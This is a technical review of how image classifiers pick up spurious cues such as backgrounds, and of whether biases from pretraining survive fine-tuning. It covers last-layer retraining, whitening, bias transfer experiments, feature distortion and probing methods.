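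The contrastive encoder did better on seven ordinary transfer tasks, including birds, aircraft and flowers, but the supervised encoder did better on the Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds. An engineer who chose between them by average transfer accuracy would have picked the one that did worse when the background was misleading.

Karthik and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet's labels favours features of the main object, while contrastive learning preserves more of the whole scene. Their other tests give this some support. On photographs of toys, the contrastive encoder did better on everything they measured, but its lead was especially large for lighting (24 points) and camera elevation (16 points). The supervised encoder also lost a smaller share of its ImageNet accuracy when they corrupted the images, for example by altering the contrast.

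A simpler explanation for the bird result, however, is that ImageNet's labels distinguish many bird species, so the supervised encoder had already been trained on something very close to the target task. The experiment also compared only one contrastive method with one supervised network, both small by current standards. It is fair evidence that the kind of pretraining can matter, but it doesn't establish that labels generally protect against misleading backgrounds.

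The problem persists with newer encoders. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent model that also learns by matching images with text. They trained on the usual version of Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and on a version where it always matches. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on a balanced test set.

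| Adaptation | CLIP, 95% | SigLIP 2, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.6 | 67.4 | 24.5 | 21.9 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 72.6 | 70.3 | 23.8 | 19.4 |

These large modern encoders were trained on huge collections of web images, but the probes did about as well as older ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds. When the misleading cue matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell far below the 50% that guessing would give. Full fine-tuning helped a little when the cue matched in 95% of training images and not at all when it matched in 100%.

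Both encoders also had a worst-group accuracy of only about 51% as zero-shot classifiers, before any training on Waterbirds. Some of the weakness may therefore come from pretraining, although the distinction between waterbirds and landbirds may also be hard to express in a short text.

Zaazou and Thomas compared a wider range of encoders on how they combine an object with its background. They represented an object, a background and the two pasted together as vectors v_a, v_b and v_ab, each of length 1, and computed the cosine similarity

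S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b)

A score of 1 means the representation of the scene points in the same direction as the sum of its parts. Among transformers of similar size, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82, encoders trained on ImageNet labels 0.72 to 0.75, the masked autoencoder 0.73, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, 0.66.

They suggest that the strong background component may explain why CLIP and SigLIP 2 make so many errors with misleading backgrounds. But that component could equally be useful, because a linear head can cancel it if it is simply added to the rest of the features. The score measures how the encoder arranges the information. How the classifier uses that information depends on the head, and therefore on the data used to train it.

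### The bird is there, but the head underuses it

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a biased classifier has learned the bird features it seems to lack. They built several versions of Waterbirds and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each. They tested every network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy (per cent).

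| Training images | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the birds misclassified most of its worst group. Yet it classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on those grey images. It had useful features of the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

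Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole Waterbirds picture was approximately its score for the bird alone plus its score for the background alone. This would explain the result, since a grey background removes the background's misleading contribution and leaves the bird's intact.

Low worst-group accuracy can come from poor extrapolation as well as from a learned shortcut. The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it couldn't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was still only 75.2%. Real backgrounds were new to it and presumably disturbed its features.

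If the encoder already represents the bird, replacing the head should be enough. The method that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out images with equal numbers from every group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
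4. Fit a logistic regression to the encoder's representations of these images, and use it as the new head.

They repeat the last two steps on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights to make the result more stable. In the earlier example, balancing the groups lowers the background's agreement with the label from 95% to 50%, so its best weight falls from 2.94 to log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to compare encoders. Ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 91.1%. They also tested group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group throughout training. Group DRO reached 90.6% by itself and 90.0% with a retrained last layer.

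So the special training made a large difference to the finished classifier but apparently didn't change how well a linear head could identify the bird from the encoder's features. Izmailov and colleagues found much the same on every dataset they tried. After they retrained the last layer, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points. The gains from those methods had come mostly from better weighting of features that ordinary training also learned.

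The datasets included satellite images and chest X-rays, which look little like the ImageNet photographs used to pretrain the encoders. On the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that detects the drain finds patients who have already been treated, so it is of little use for diagnosis.

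Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining had a very large effect on the quality of the features, while strong regularisation brought no significant improvement on most datasets. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary test data also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. With ConvNeXt, a modern pretrained network, ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

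The newer image-text encoders also fit this pattern. Linear probes trained on the biased data had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. When Zaazou and Thomas retrained the last layer with balanced data, these rose to 91.3% and 92.2%. The last layer accounts for almost all of this gap of 25 to 30 points.

Retraining gives similar results across papers, but the baselines differ more. Ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, or on a close copy of it, gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 68.8% for Izmailov and colleagues and 73.8% for Kirichenko and colleagues. A ten-point improvement over another paper's baseline may therefore come from the training settings rather than the method.

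Last-layer retraining also requires someone to know that the background is the problem and label it in the held-out images. The method can't work if every available photo of a waterbird shows it on water, so Zaazou and Thomas left it out of their tests at 100% correlation. The encoder may still represent the bird well, but nothing in the data would train the head to use the bird rather than the background.

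### When the feature itself is damaged

Retraining the head can't recover information that a linear classifier can no longer extract from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this loss using images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label and showed another digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). The 0 or 1 was the spurious feature and agreed with the label on 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

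They trained ResNet-20 networks on these pictures from scratch. When the top digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. But a linear classifier fitted to balanced data could still identify the harder digit or the clothing from the same representation with high accuracy, though not the vehicles. When the top digit disagreed with the label in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the linear classifier could identify the vehicles well too.

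This partly answers the more pessimistic results about simplicity bias, because Shah and colleagues measured which feature determined the network's answer, not what its representation contained. But the intended feature doesn't always survive training, since Hermann and Lampinen found some features hard to recover afterward.

Even where the intended feature survives, it may be less accurately represented. Yang and colleagues report results for pictures in which the top digit agreed with the label 99% of the time. For clothing, direct training reached 97% accuracy and last-layer retraining reached 94%. For vehicles, the figures were 90% and 81%. In both cases, the retrained networks made about twice as many errors as the directly trained ones.

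Yang and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that biased training prevented the network from learning some of the features it needed. That is plausible, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair to retraining. Yang and colleagues describe the higher figures as coming from training directly on balanced data. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, the reference network was trained and tested on pictures with the top half blacked out, and they call its result an upper bound. If Yang and colleagues took their figures from that experiment, part of the gap exists because the reference network had an easier test. The new head also had to learn from a held-out set, while the reference network could adjust all its weights.

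These small networks had no pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and it kept excellent bird features even when the background always matched the bird. ImageNet pretraining may explain the difference, since it gave the network bird features before it trained on biased data that might have kept it from learning them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but they suggest that pretraining can ensure that a good feature is available without ensuring that the classifier uses it.

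### Why a probe favours high-variance directions

The head may also rely more on background features because they have larger values, which tend to influence a linear classifier more. Holstege and colleagues show how this happens in linear probes by rewriting the penalty that most probes place on large weights.

Suppose the representations *x* have an average of zero. Their covariance matrix has perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, and the representations have variance λₖ along direction uₖ. For every direction with some variance, define

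zₖ = (uₖ·x) / √λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ·w)

Here zₖ is an image's position along the direction, in standard deviations, and vₖ is how much the probe's score changes when the image moves by one standard deviation. The square roots cancel in the product, so the score is

w·x = Σ vₖ zₖ

The probe ignores any direction without variance, because a weight there would add to the penalty without changing the score. The penalty is therefore

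‖w‖² = Σ (uₖ·w)² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

For the same influence on the score, a direction with more variance adds less to the penalty. With vₖ = 1, a direction with variance 25 adds 0.04, while one with variance 1 adds 1. If the background varies much more than the bird across the representations, a probe can use the background to separate most of the training images with a small penalty.

Gradient descent has the same preference without the penalty. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights still approach the direction of the vector w with the smallest ‖w‖² among all those that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin.

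Whitening replaces *x* with *z*, which has variance 1 in every direction, so the penalty becomes Σ vₖ². For a linear probe on centred data, this penalty is equivalent to the simplest form of spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores.

Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for an artificial problem with an intended feature, a spurious feature of scale γ, and more noise features than training examples. In their simulations, the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, and both features vary slightly at random. With those values, their formula gives a contribution to the score of about 0.97 from the intended feature and 0.02 from the spurious one, whatever γ is. With scale no longer a factor, the intended feature contributes more because it is more reliable.

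On real data, the benefit of whitening depended on the task. The 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds required no group labels or extra images, but there was no significant gain on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to last-layer retraining, which helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that variance isn't the whole explanation. Standardisation, a simpler method than whitening, gives each coordinate of the representation the same variance but leaves the correlations between coordinates. By the paper's measure, it also made probes rely less on high-variance directions. But whitening beat it by 23.6 points on Waterbirds, so standardisation did about 10 points worse than no adjustment.

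Holstege and colleagues had first fine-tuned their encoders on the biased data, which may itself have increased the variance along the background's direction. So we can't tell from the 13.5 points how much whitening would help a probe on an encoder that had only been pretrained. The team got similar results with DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, but they had fine-tuned it on the biased data too.

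Whitening uses no information about which feature is intended, so it helps if the spurious feature has a large variance and could do harm if the intended one does. It can also magnify noise when there are about as many training examples as dimensions, because some directions then appear to have almost no variance and whitening stretches them enormously. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before dividing by them.

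### Changing the data instead

If the target data determine which features the classifier uses, a small set of better data might help more than a large, biased set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where most blonds are women. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a second version of each with the other hair colour, changing only the pixels in and around the hair. In the resulting 64 images, the blonds and non-blonds match in age, hairstyle and everything else about the person except hair colour.

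They fine-tuned CLIP on these 64 images and, separately, on the full CelebA training set of more than 160,000. Fine-tuning on the full set produced very little effective robustness, while fine-tuning on the 64 edited images produced high effective robustness and high accuracy, even though none of them showed a man. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust but needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy.

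The result fits the rule of thumb well. The edited images removed the link between hair colour and gender, and pretraining helped the classifier extend to men what it had learned from images of women. The figure of 64 understates the effort, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such sets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Someone also had to decide that only hair colour should differ within each pair.

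Pretraining and retraining the last layer can complement each other in the same way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them on satellite images, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. Models usually do worse on this data in regions with few training images. Each method improved robustness, and the combination improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different test images, which is good evidence that they address different failures.

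The hardest case is still target data with no exceptions to the misleading cue. Zaazou and Thomas address it by retraining the encoder before applying it to those data. They paste a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the encoder's representations. The average keeps the object's contribution and a generic background component that is the same for every class. They then train the encoder to produce that average for the object on any background. On Waterbirds with perfectly matching backgrounds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of linear probes from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2.

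The same encoders, trained instead to name the type of bird in the same pasted pictures, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 71.4% and 76.8%, so the gain didn't come just from the extra pictures. But those pictures combine birds and scenes from the same two collections that Waterbirds uses, which makes Waterbirds a favourable test. On real photographs of birds in unusual surroundings, the method still raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points.

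This approach works only if someone knows in advance that the background is misleading and can separate it from the object. The encoder also becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, so it would be a poor choice for classifying scenes. Zaazou and Thomas point out that it can't help with CelebA, because no one can cut the hair out of a photograph and combine it with a randomly chosen gender.

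## Do biases from pretraining survive adaptation to a new task?

In Waterbirds, the misleading cue is in the target data. But even if an engineer removed every misleading background, the classifier could still be biased, because the encoder may have learned a bias during pretraining. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues call this bias transfer.

A linear classifier shows why biases from pretraining might survive adaptation. Fine-tuning doesn't change its weights in directions absent from the target data, such as the night coordinate in the earlier example. A bias that involves something missing from the target data therefore remains. We need experiments to find out whether deep networks behave the same way.

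### Yellow squares on dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a bias themselves so that they knew what to look for. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to several target datasets that contained no squares. Finally, they pasted the square onto test images and measured how often it turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

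P(answer with the square is wrong | answer without the square is correct)

The square might cause some errors in any network, so they ran the same test on a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

With a frozen encoder, the square consistently caused more errors in the network pretrained on the altered dogs. Full fine-tuning reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Squares on a small share of the pretraining images were enough to cause it. Adding more squares made the pretrained network more sensitive to them, but had no clear effect on the adapted network's sensitivity. An engineer therefore can't judge the risk just by measuring how strongly the pretrained network responds to a cue.

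Next, Salman and colleagues put squares into the target training images, equally often in every class, so the square didn't predict the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but some of it remained when the encoder was frozen. A new head and balanced data had fixed most of the problem on Waterbirds, but they weren't enough here. Perhaps the square changes the same features that the head needs to tell the classes apart, so the head can't ignore the square without losing useful information. Full fine-tuning can also change the features.

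When the target data contains no squares, whether the bias survives full fine-tuning may depend on the architecture. Salman and colleagues tried other standard architectures on CIFAR-10, and the bias again transferred with frozen encoders. But after full fine-tuning, every architecture other than ResNet-18 seemed more resistant to the square.

### Cues from ordinary photographs

Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally, since yellow squares are artificial. They pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on COCO photographs in which every dog appeared with people and no cat did. They then adapted it to 485 new photographs of each animal, none of which showed a person. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, both with a frozen encoder and after full fine-tuning.

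A similar experiment used age and gender in CelebA. The pretraining task was to tell old faces from young ones, and the data contained 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The target task was the same, with 10,000 new faces, half of them old and half young. In one version all the faces were women's, in another 20% were men's, and in a third men and women were equally common. In every version, the network pretrained on the skewed faces was more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced faces, even after full fine-tuning on the fully balanced set.

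That last result is puzzling, since full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the yellow square. One possible reason is that the pretraining and target tasks were the same, so the network started with few errors to learn from. Training may also have been too short. With the settings the paper lists (20 passes over the data in batches of 1,024 images), fine-tuning on 10,000 faces takes only about 200 weight updates.

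In all these experiments, the researchers had made the pretraining data more biased than usual, but their last test used ordinary ImageNet. Pasting a yellow disc onto photographs shifted an ImageNet network's answers towards "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern shifted them towards "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither class, yet when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and pasted the same patterns onto its test images, the answers became heavily skewed, with the chain pattern pushing them towards one class. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected. The chain pattern had similar effects on ImageNet networks adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes.

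This result matters most in practice because nobody had tampered with the pretraining data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of target data can't explain the result. But the test doesn't measure how many errors the bias causes on ordinary images, where such patterns are rarer.

The table shows whether a bias from pretraining was still measurable after adaptation.

| Cue learned in pretraining | Target data | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
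|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | no squares | yes | yes, but weaker |
| Yellow square | squares equally common in every class | yes | no |
| People with dogs | no people | yes | yes |
| Gender with age | women only | yes | yes |
| Gender with age | men and women, balanced by age | yes | yes |
| Tennis ball or fence | CIFAR-10, which has neither class | yes | yes |

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, tested a fine-tuned network, a linear probe and a network trained from scratch on a photograph of a bird. All three classified the species correctly when everything except the bird's head and tail was blurred. When the researchers also uncovered a patch showing a bird feeder, only the network trained from scratch was still correct. They attribute the errors to photographs of another bird in the pretraining data, where that kind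 of head often appeared with a feeder.

Yang, Huang and Wei also report that the network trained from scratch was right on 3.08% of the bird test images that the fine-tuned one got wrong. Any two networks disagree on some images, so bias from pretraining may account for only a few of these cases.

### When target data overwrite the bias

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify faces as men's or women's, which gave it strong gender features. For comparison, they pretrained three control networks to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes in CelebA, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often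 the network detects an attribute that isn't there.

The gender network ended up more biased than any of the controls for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), and no more biased than the controls for the other seven.

The inherited bias was larger for attributes that were more strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and for attributes that were harder to learn than gender. To measure relative difficulty, Wang and Russakovsky trained networks on images in which gender and the attribute always went together, then tested which of the two the networks had learned better. The second effect is another case of simplicity bias, except that here the network had already learned the easier feature to some extent during pretraining. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates come from only 22 observations and are imprecise. The estimated effect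 of correlation, for example, was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

The gender network and a control became equally biased at around 512 target images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. Earrings still count among the four affected attributes at 1,024 images, so the inherited bias at that point was probably slight. Networks trained from scratch were less biased, but also less accurate until they had the full training set of about 130,000 images.

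More target data don't always help. In an experiment with COCO photographs in which the objects strongly predicted gender, increasing the number of target images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between the gender network and its control. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the network kept learning the correlation because it was so useful for the target task.

They also tested whether more balanced fine-tuning data could reduce the bias. In one set of 1,024 faces, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. After fine-tuning on these faces, an encoder pretrained with the self-supervised method MoCo wrongly detected eyebags more often in men than in women, by 46 percentage points. When they raised the women's share to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points, while AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random face with eyebags above a random face without them, stayed at 0.88. At a 40% share,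 the gap was 5 points and AUC fell slightly to 0.85.

Collecting more pictures of women with eyebags takes effort. Giving more weight to those already in the data also helped, though not as much. Reweighting to the equivalent of 30% narrowed the gap from 45 to 34 points.

These improvements are useful, but they don't isolate the bias from pretraining. Four in five people with eyebags in the original target data were men, so the network learned to associate eyebags with men from the target data themselves. The experiment shows that better target data reduce the total bias, whatever its source.

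Wang and Russakovsky found similar results for another kind of bias, in which the pretraining data contain few examples of some variety of an object. They fine-tuned two encoders on 128 photographs of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. On other Dollar Street images, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, and one pretrained on a more diverse collection reached 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, from about 13 photographs to about 26, lifted the ImageNet encoder's accuracy to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining data gave.

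### Frozen layers or missing cues?

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network. This explanation fits the experiment with yellow squares in every class, where the bias survived in frozen encoders and disappeared after full fine-tuning. It doesn't fit the other results, where reliance on people, gender, tennis balls and fences survived full fine-tuning.

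A better explanation is that target data can be called "unbiased" either because the cue is present but unrelated to the label, or because the cue is missing. Wang and Russakovsky's target data contained both men and women, so a network that relied too much on gender could make errors that training could correct. CIFAR-10 has no fence class, and a network that responds oddly to fences can still classify the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, so more images of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

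On this reading, the two papers mostly agree. Target data can overwrite an inherited bias if they contain the cue in enough different combinations with the label and if training can change the encoder. The papers disagree about the balanced faces. Wang and Russakovsky found that about 4,096 images were enough to remove the effect of pretraining, even for eyebags, while Salman and colleagues still found an effect with 10,000. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Salman and colleagues' pretraining taught the link between gender and age directly, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's taught only gender. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best training settings for their networks. Neither group tested which difference is responsible.

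Careful curation therefore works best against biases that somebody has already thought of. An engineer can easily add women with eyebags to a dataset, but few people would think to add fences to a dataset of birds.

### Newer encoders

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether social biases in CLIP encoders carry over to systems built on them. They chose ten encoders with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, froze each one, and trained a small network to connect it to a frozen language model, so that the combined system could answer questions about pictures and write captions. They then calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation, across several measures of bias and attributes such as gender and skin tone. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

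This is weaker evidence against bias transfer than it may seem. With only ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The experiment also had no unbiased encoder for comparison. If all ten passed on much the same bias, the correlations could still be close to zero.

A single bias score can also miss the bias that matters for a task. Ramos and colleagues measured 29 CLIP encoders on the same photographs and found that the encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars.

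The researchers think bias transfer was hard to find because each encoder had to adapt to the same language model. On their measure, the average similarity between the encoders' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after adaptation. This could explain why the adapted systems had similar biases, but it doesn't show that the systems were unbiased or that none of their biases came from pretraining.

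Pretraining can also pass on a bias and still leave the classifier less biased overall. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much transformers rely on where things appear in an image. ImageNet pretraining seemed to pass on some of this reliance, but the fine-tuned networks relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch.

A recent medical example is harder to assess. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) studied a transformer pretrained on the large version of ImageNet. The model has 144 attention heads, which select the parts of an image to draw information from. One head concentrated on text in the corner of 123 out of 200 chest X-rays before fine-tuning, and 121 after full fine-tuning on X-rays.

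The head's attention persisted, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a separate X-ray classifier, 4.9% of answers changed on the images where it had focused on the text and 5.2% on the others. They also say that such text correlates with how common a disease is at each hospital. The attention may therefore have persisted because the text helped predict disease in the target data.

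### The risks of full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning removed more inherited bias than training only a new head did, but it can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how this happens in a linear network.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the encoder computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The head multiplies h by a number *v*, so *v* should be 2. In the target data, however, x₂ is always 0.

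A linear probe learns v = 2 from these data, and its predictions are also correct when x₂ isn't 0. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, but b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. If v starts at 0 and the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The network now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly, but the coefficient of x₂ should be 2. Stopping earlier would make this error larger because v would be smaller.

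The problem comes from training the encoder while the head is still poor. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the full model with that probe as the initial head. In the example, the probe already has no error, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

The table compares the three methods on real images. It gives their average accuracy, in per cent, on test images like the target data and on ten sets of images that differ from it, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches.

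| Adaptation | Similar images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten sets of changed images. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators tried to copy the original datasets closely. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. These results match the theory, which assumes good features and a large change in the images.

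The evidence that distortion causes the gap is more mixed. On one dataset of animals, full fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training data by 0.0188 on average and those of changed images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the first number will be larger, but the difference is small. Better evidence comes from fine-tuning that starts from a probe, which moved the features much less and was more accurate on the changed images.

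Zaazou and Thomas's tests on Waterbirds showed that starting from a probe doesn't solve the problem of misleading cues. Because the method keeps the encoder close to its pretrained state, it may preserve inherited biases along with the good features.

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared the same three methods on more measures, including accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to deliberate attacks. No method was best on every measure. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was ahead on nearly all of them. On DomainNet, where the networks learned from sketches, full fine-tuning reached 45.2% accuracy on other kinds of pictures, compared with 80.1% for a linear probe. Under attack, however, its accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 17.7% for the probe.

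How much fine-tuning changes the encoder doesn't show whether it helped. Trivedi and colleagues measured the similarity between the representations before and after full fine-tuning, where 1 means no change. It was 0.68 on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning worked best, and 0.61 on DomainNet, where it hurt accuracy most. On the animal dataset it was 0.78, yet the fine-tuned network was still about ten points less accurate than the probe on changed images.

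## How can one find out which features a network uses?

Researchers have several tests to find out which features a finished classifier relies on, and each measures something different. Some show what a representation contains, while others change the image or the network and record the effect on the classifier's answer. These tests are more direct than measuring how much the network changed during fine-tuning or how accurate it is on ordinary test images, neither of which identifies those features.

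### What a probe can show

Researchers can train a linear probe to identify any property of the input, including a suspected spurious feature such as the background. They usually take high accuracy as evidence that the representation encodes the property. But the probe may have learned the task mostly by itself, using the representation only to recognise individual examples and memorise their labels.

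Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with text. Their probes had to name each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo's training can't have taught it these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

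selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table compares three probes on the same representation, in per cent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could also memorise almost any set of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 to 26.0).

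*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. The control task is also hard to adapt to images. Most photographs, unlike words, occur only once, so a probe trained on random labels for individual photographs could not predict the labels of new ones. An image version might give each bird species a random label instead.

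Even a highly selective probe shows only that a feature is readable, not that the network uses it.

### Removing a feature from the representation

If a network uses a feature, deleting that feature should change its answers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's representation, deleted the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. Then they passed the reduced representation to BERT's final layer and measured how well it predicted words.

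Deleting any part of a representation can lower accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they supplied the deleted property as a separate input and retrained the final layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

The table shows the results in per cent. Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

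| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
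| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The first row is weak evidence, because BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions and deleting 738 of them at random did almost as much harm. The coarse parts of speech are clearer evidence, because deleting them caused a drop of 32 points, compared with about 4 for random deletion.

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Yet deleting this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, they found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much deleting it reduced BERT's accuracy.

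The result also depends on the input, since a feature that a network ignores on one kind of input may matter on another. In these tests, the sentence still contained the word that BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as BERT's pretraining does, deleting the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, about a percentage point more than random deletion did.

This method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a network with nonlinear layers could still recover the property. It may also remove too much. In Waterbirds, the bird and background usually match, so a classifier trained to identify the background could rely partly on the bird. Deleting the directions it used would then damage the bird features too. The researcher would need balanced images to separate the bird features from the background features. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic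 Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests whether two other methods remove a property more precisely.

### Altering and regrouping the test images

Changing the image avoids these difficulties. If pasting a yellow square onto a photo of a dog changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is sensitive to yellow squares, regardless of where the network represents them. Cue-conflict images and worst-group accuracy also measure how a cue affects the answer. Someone has to suspect a cue before using any of these tests to check for it.

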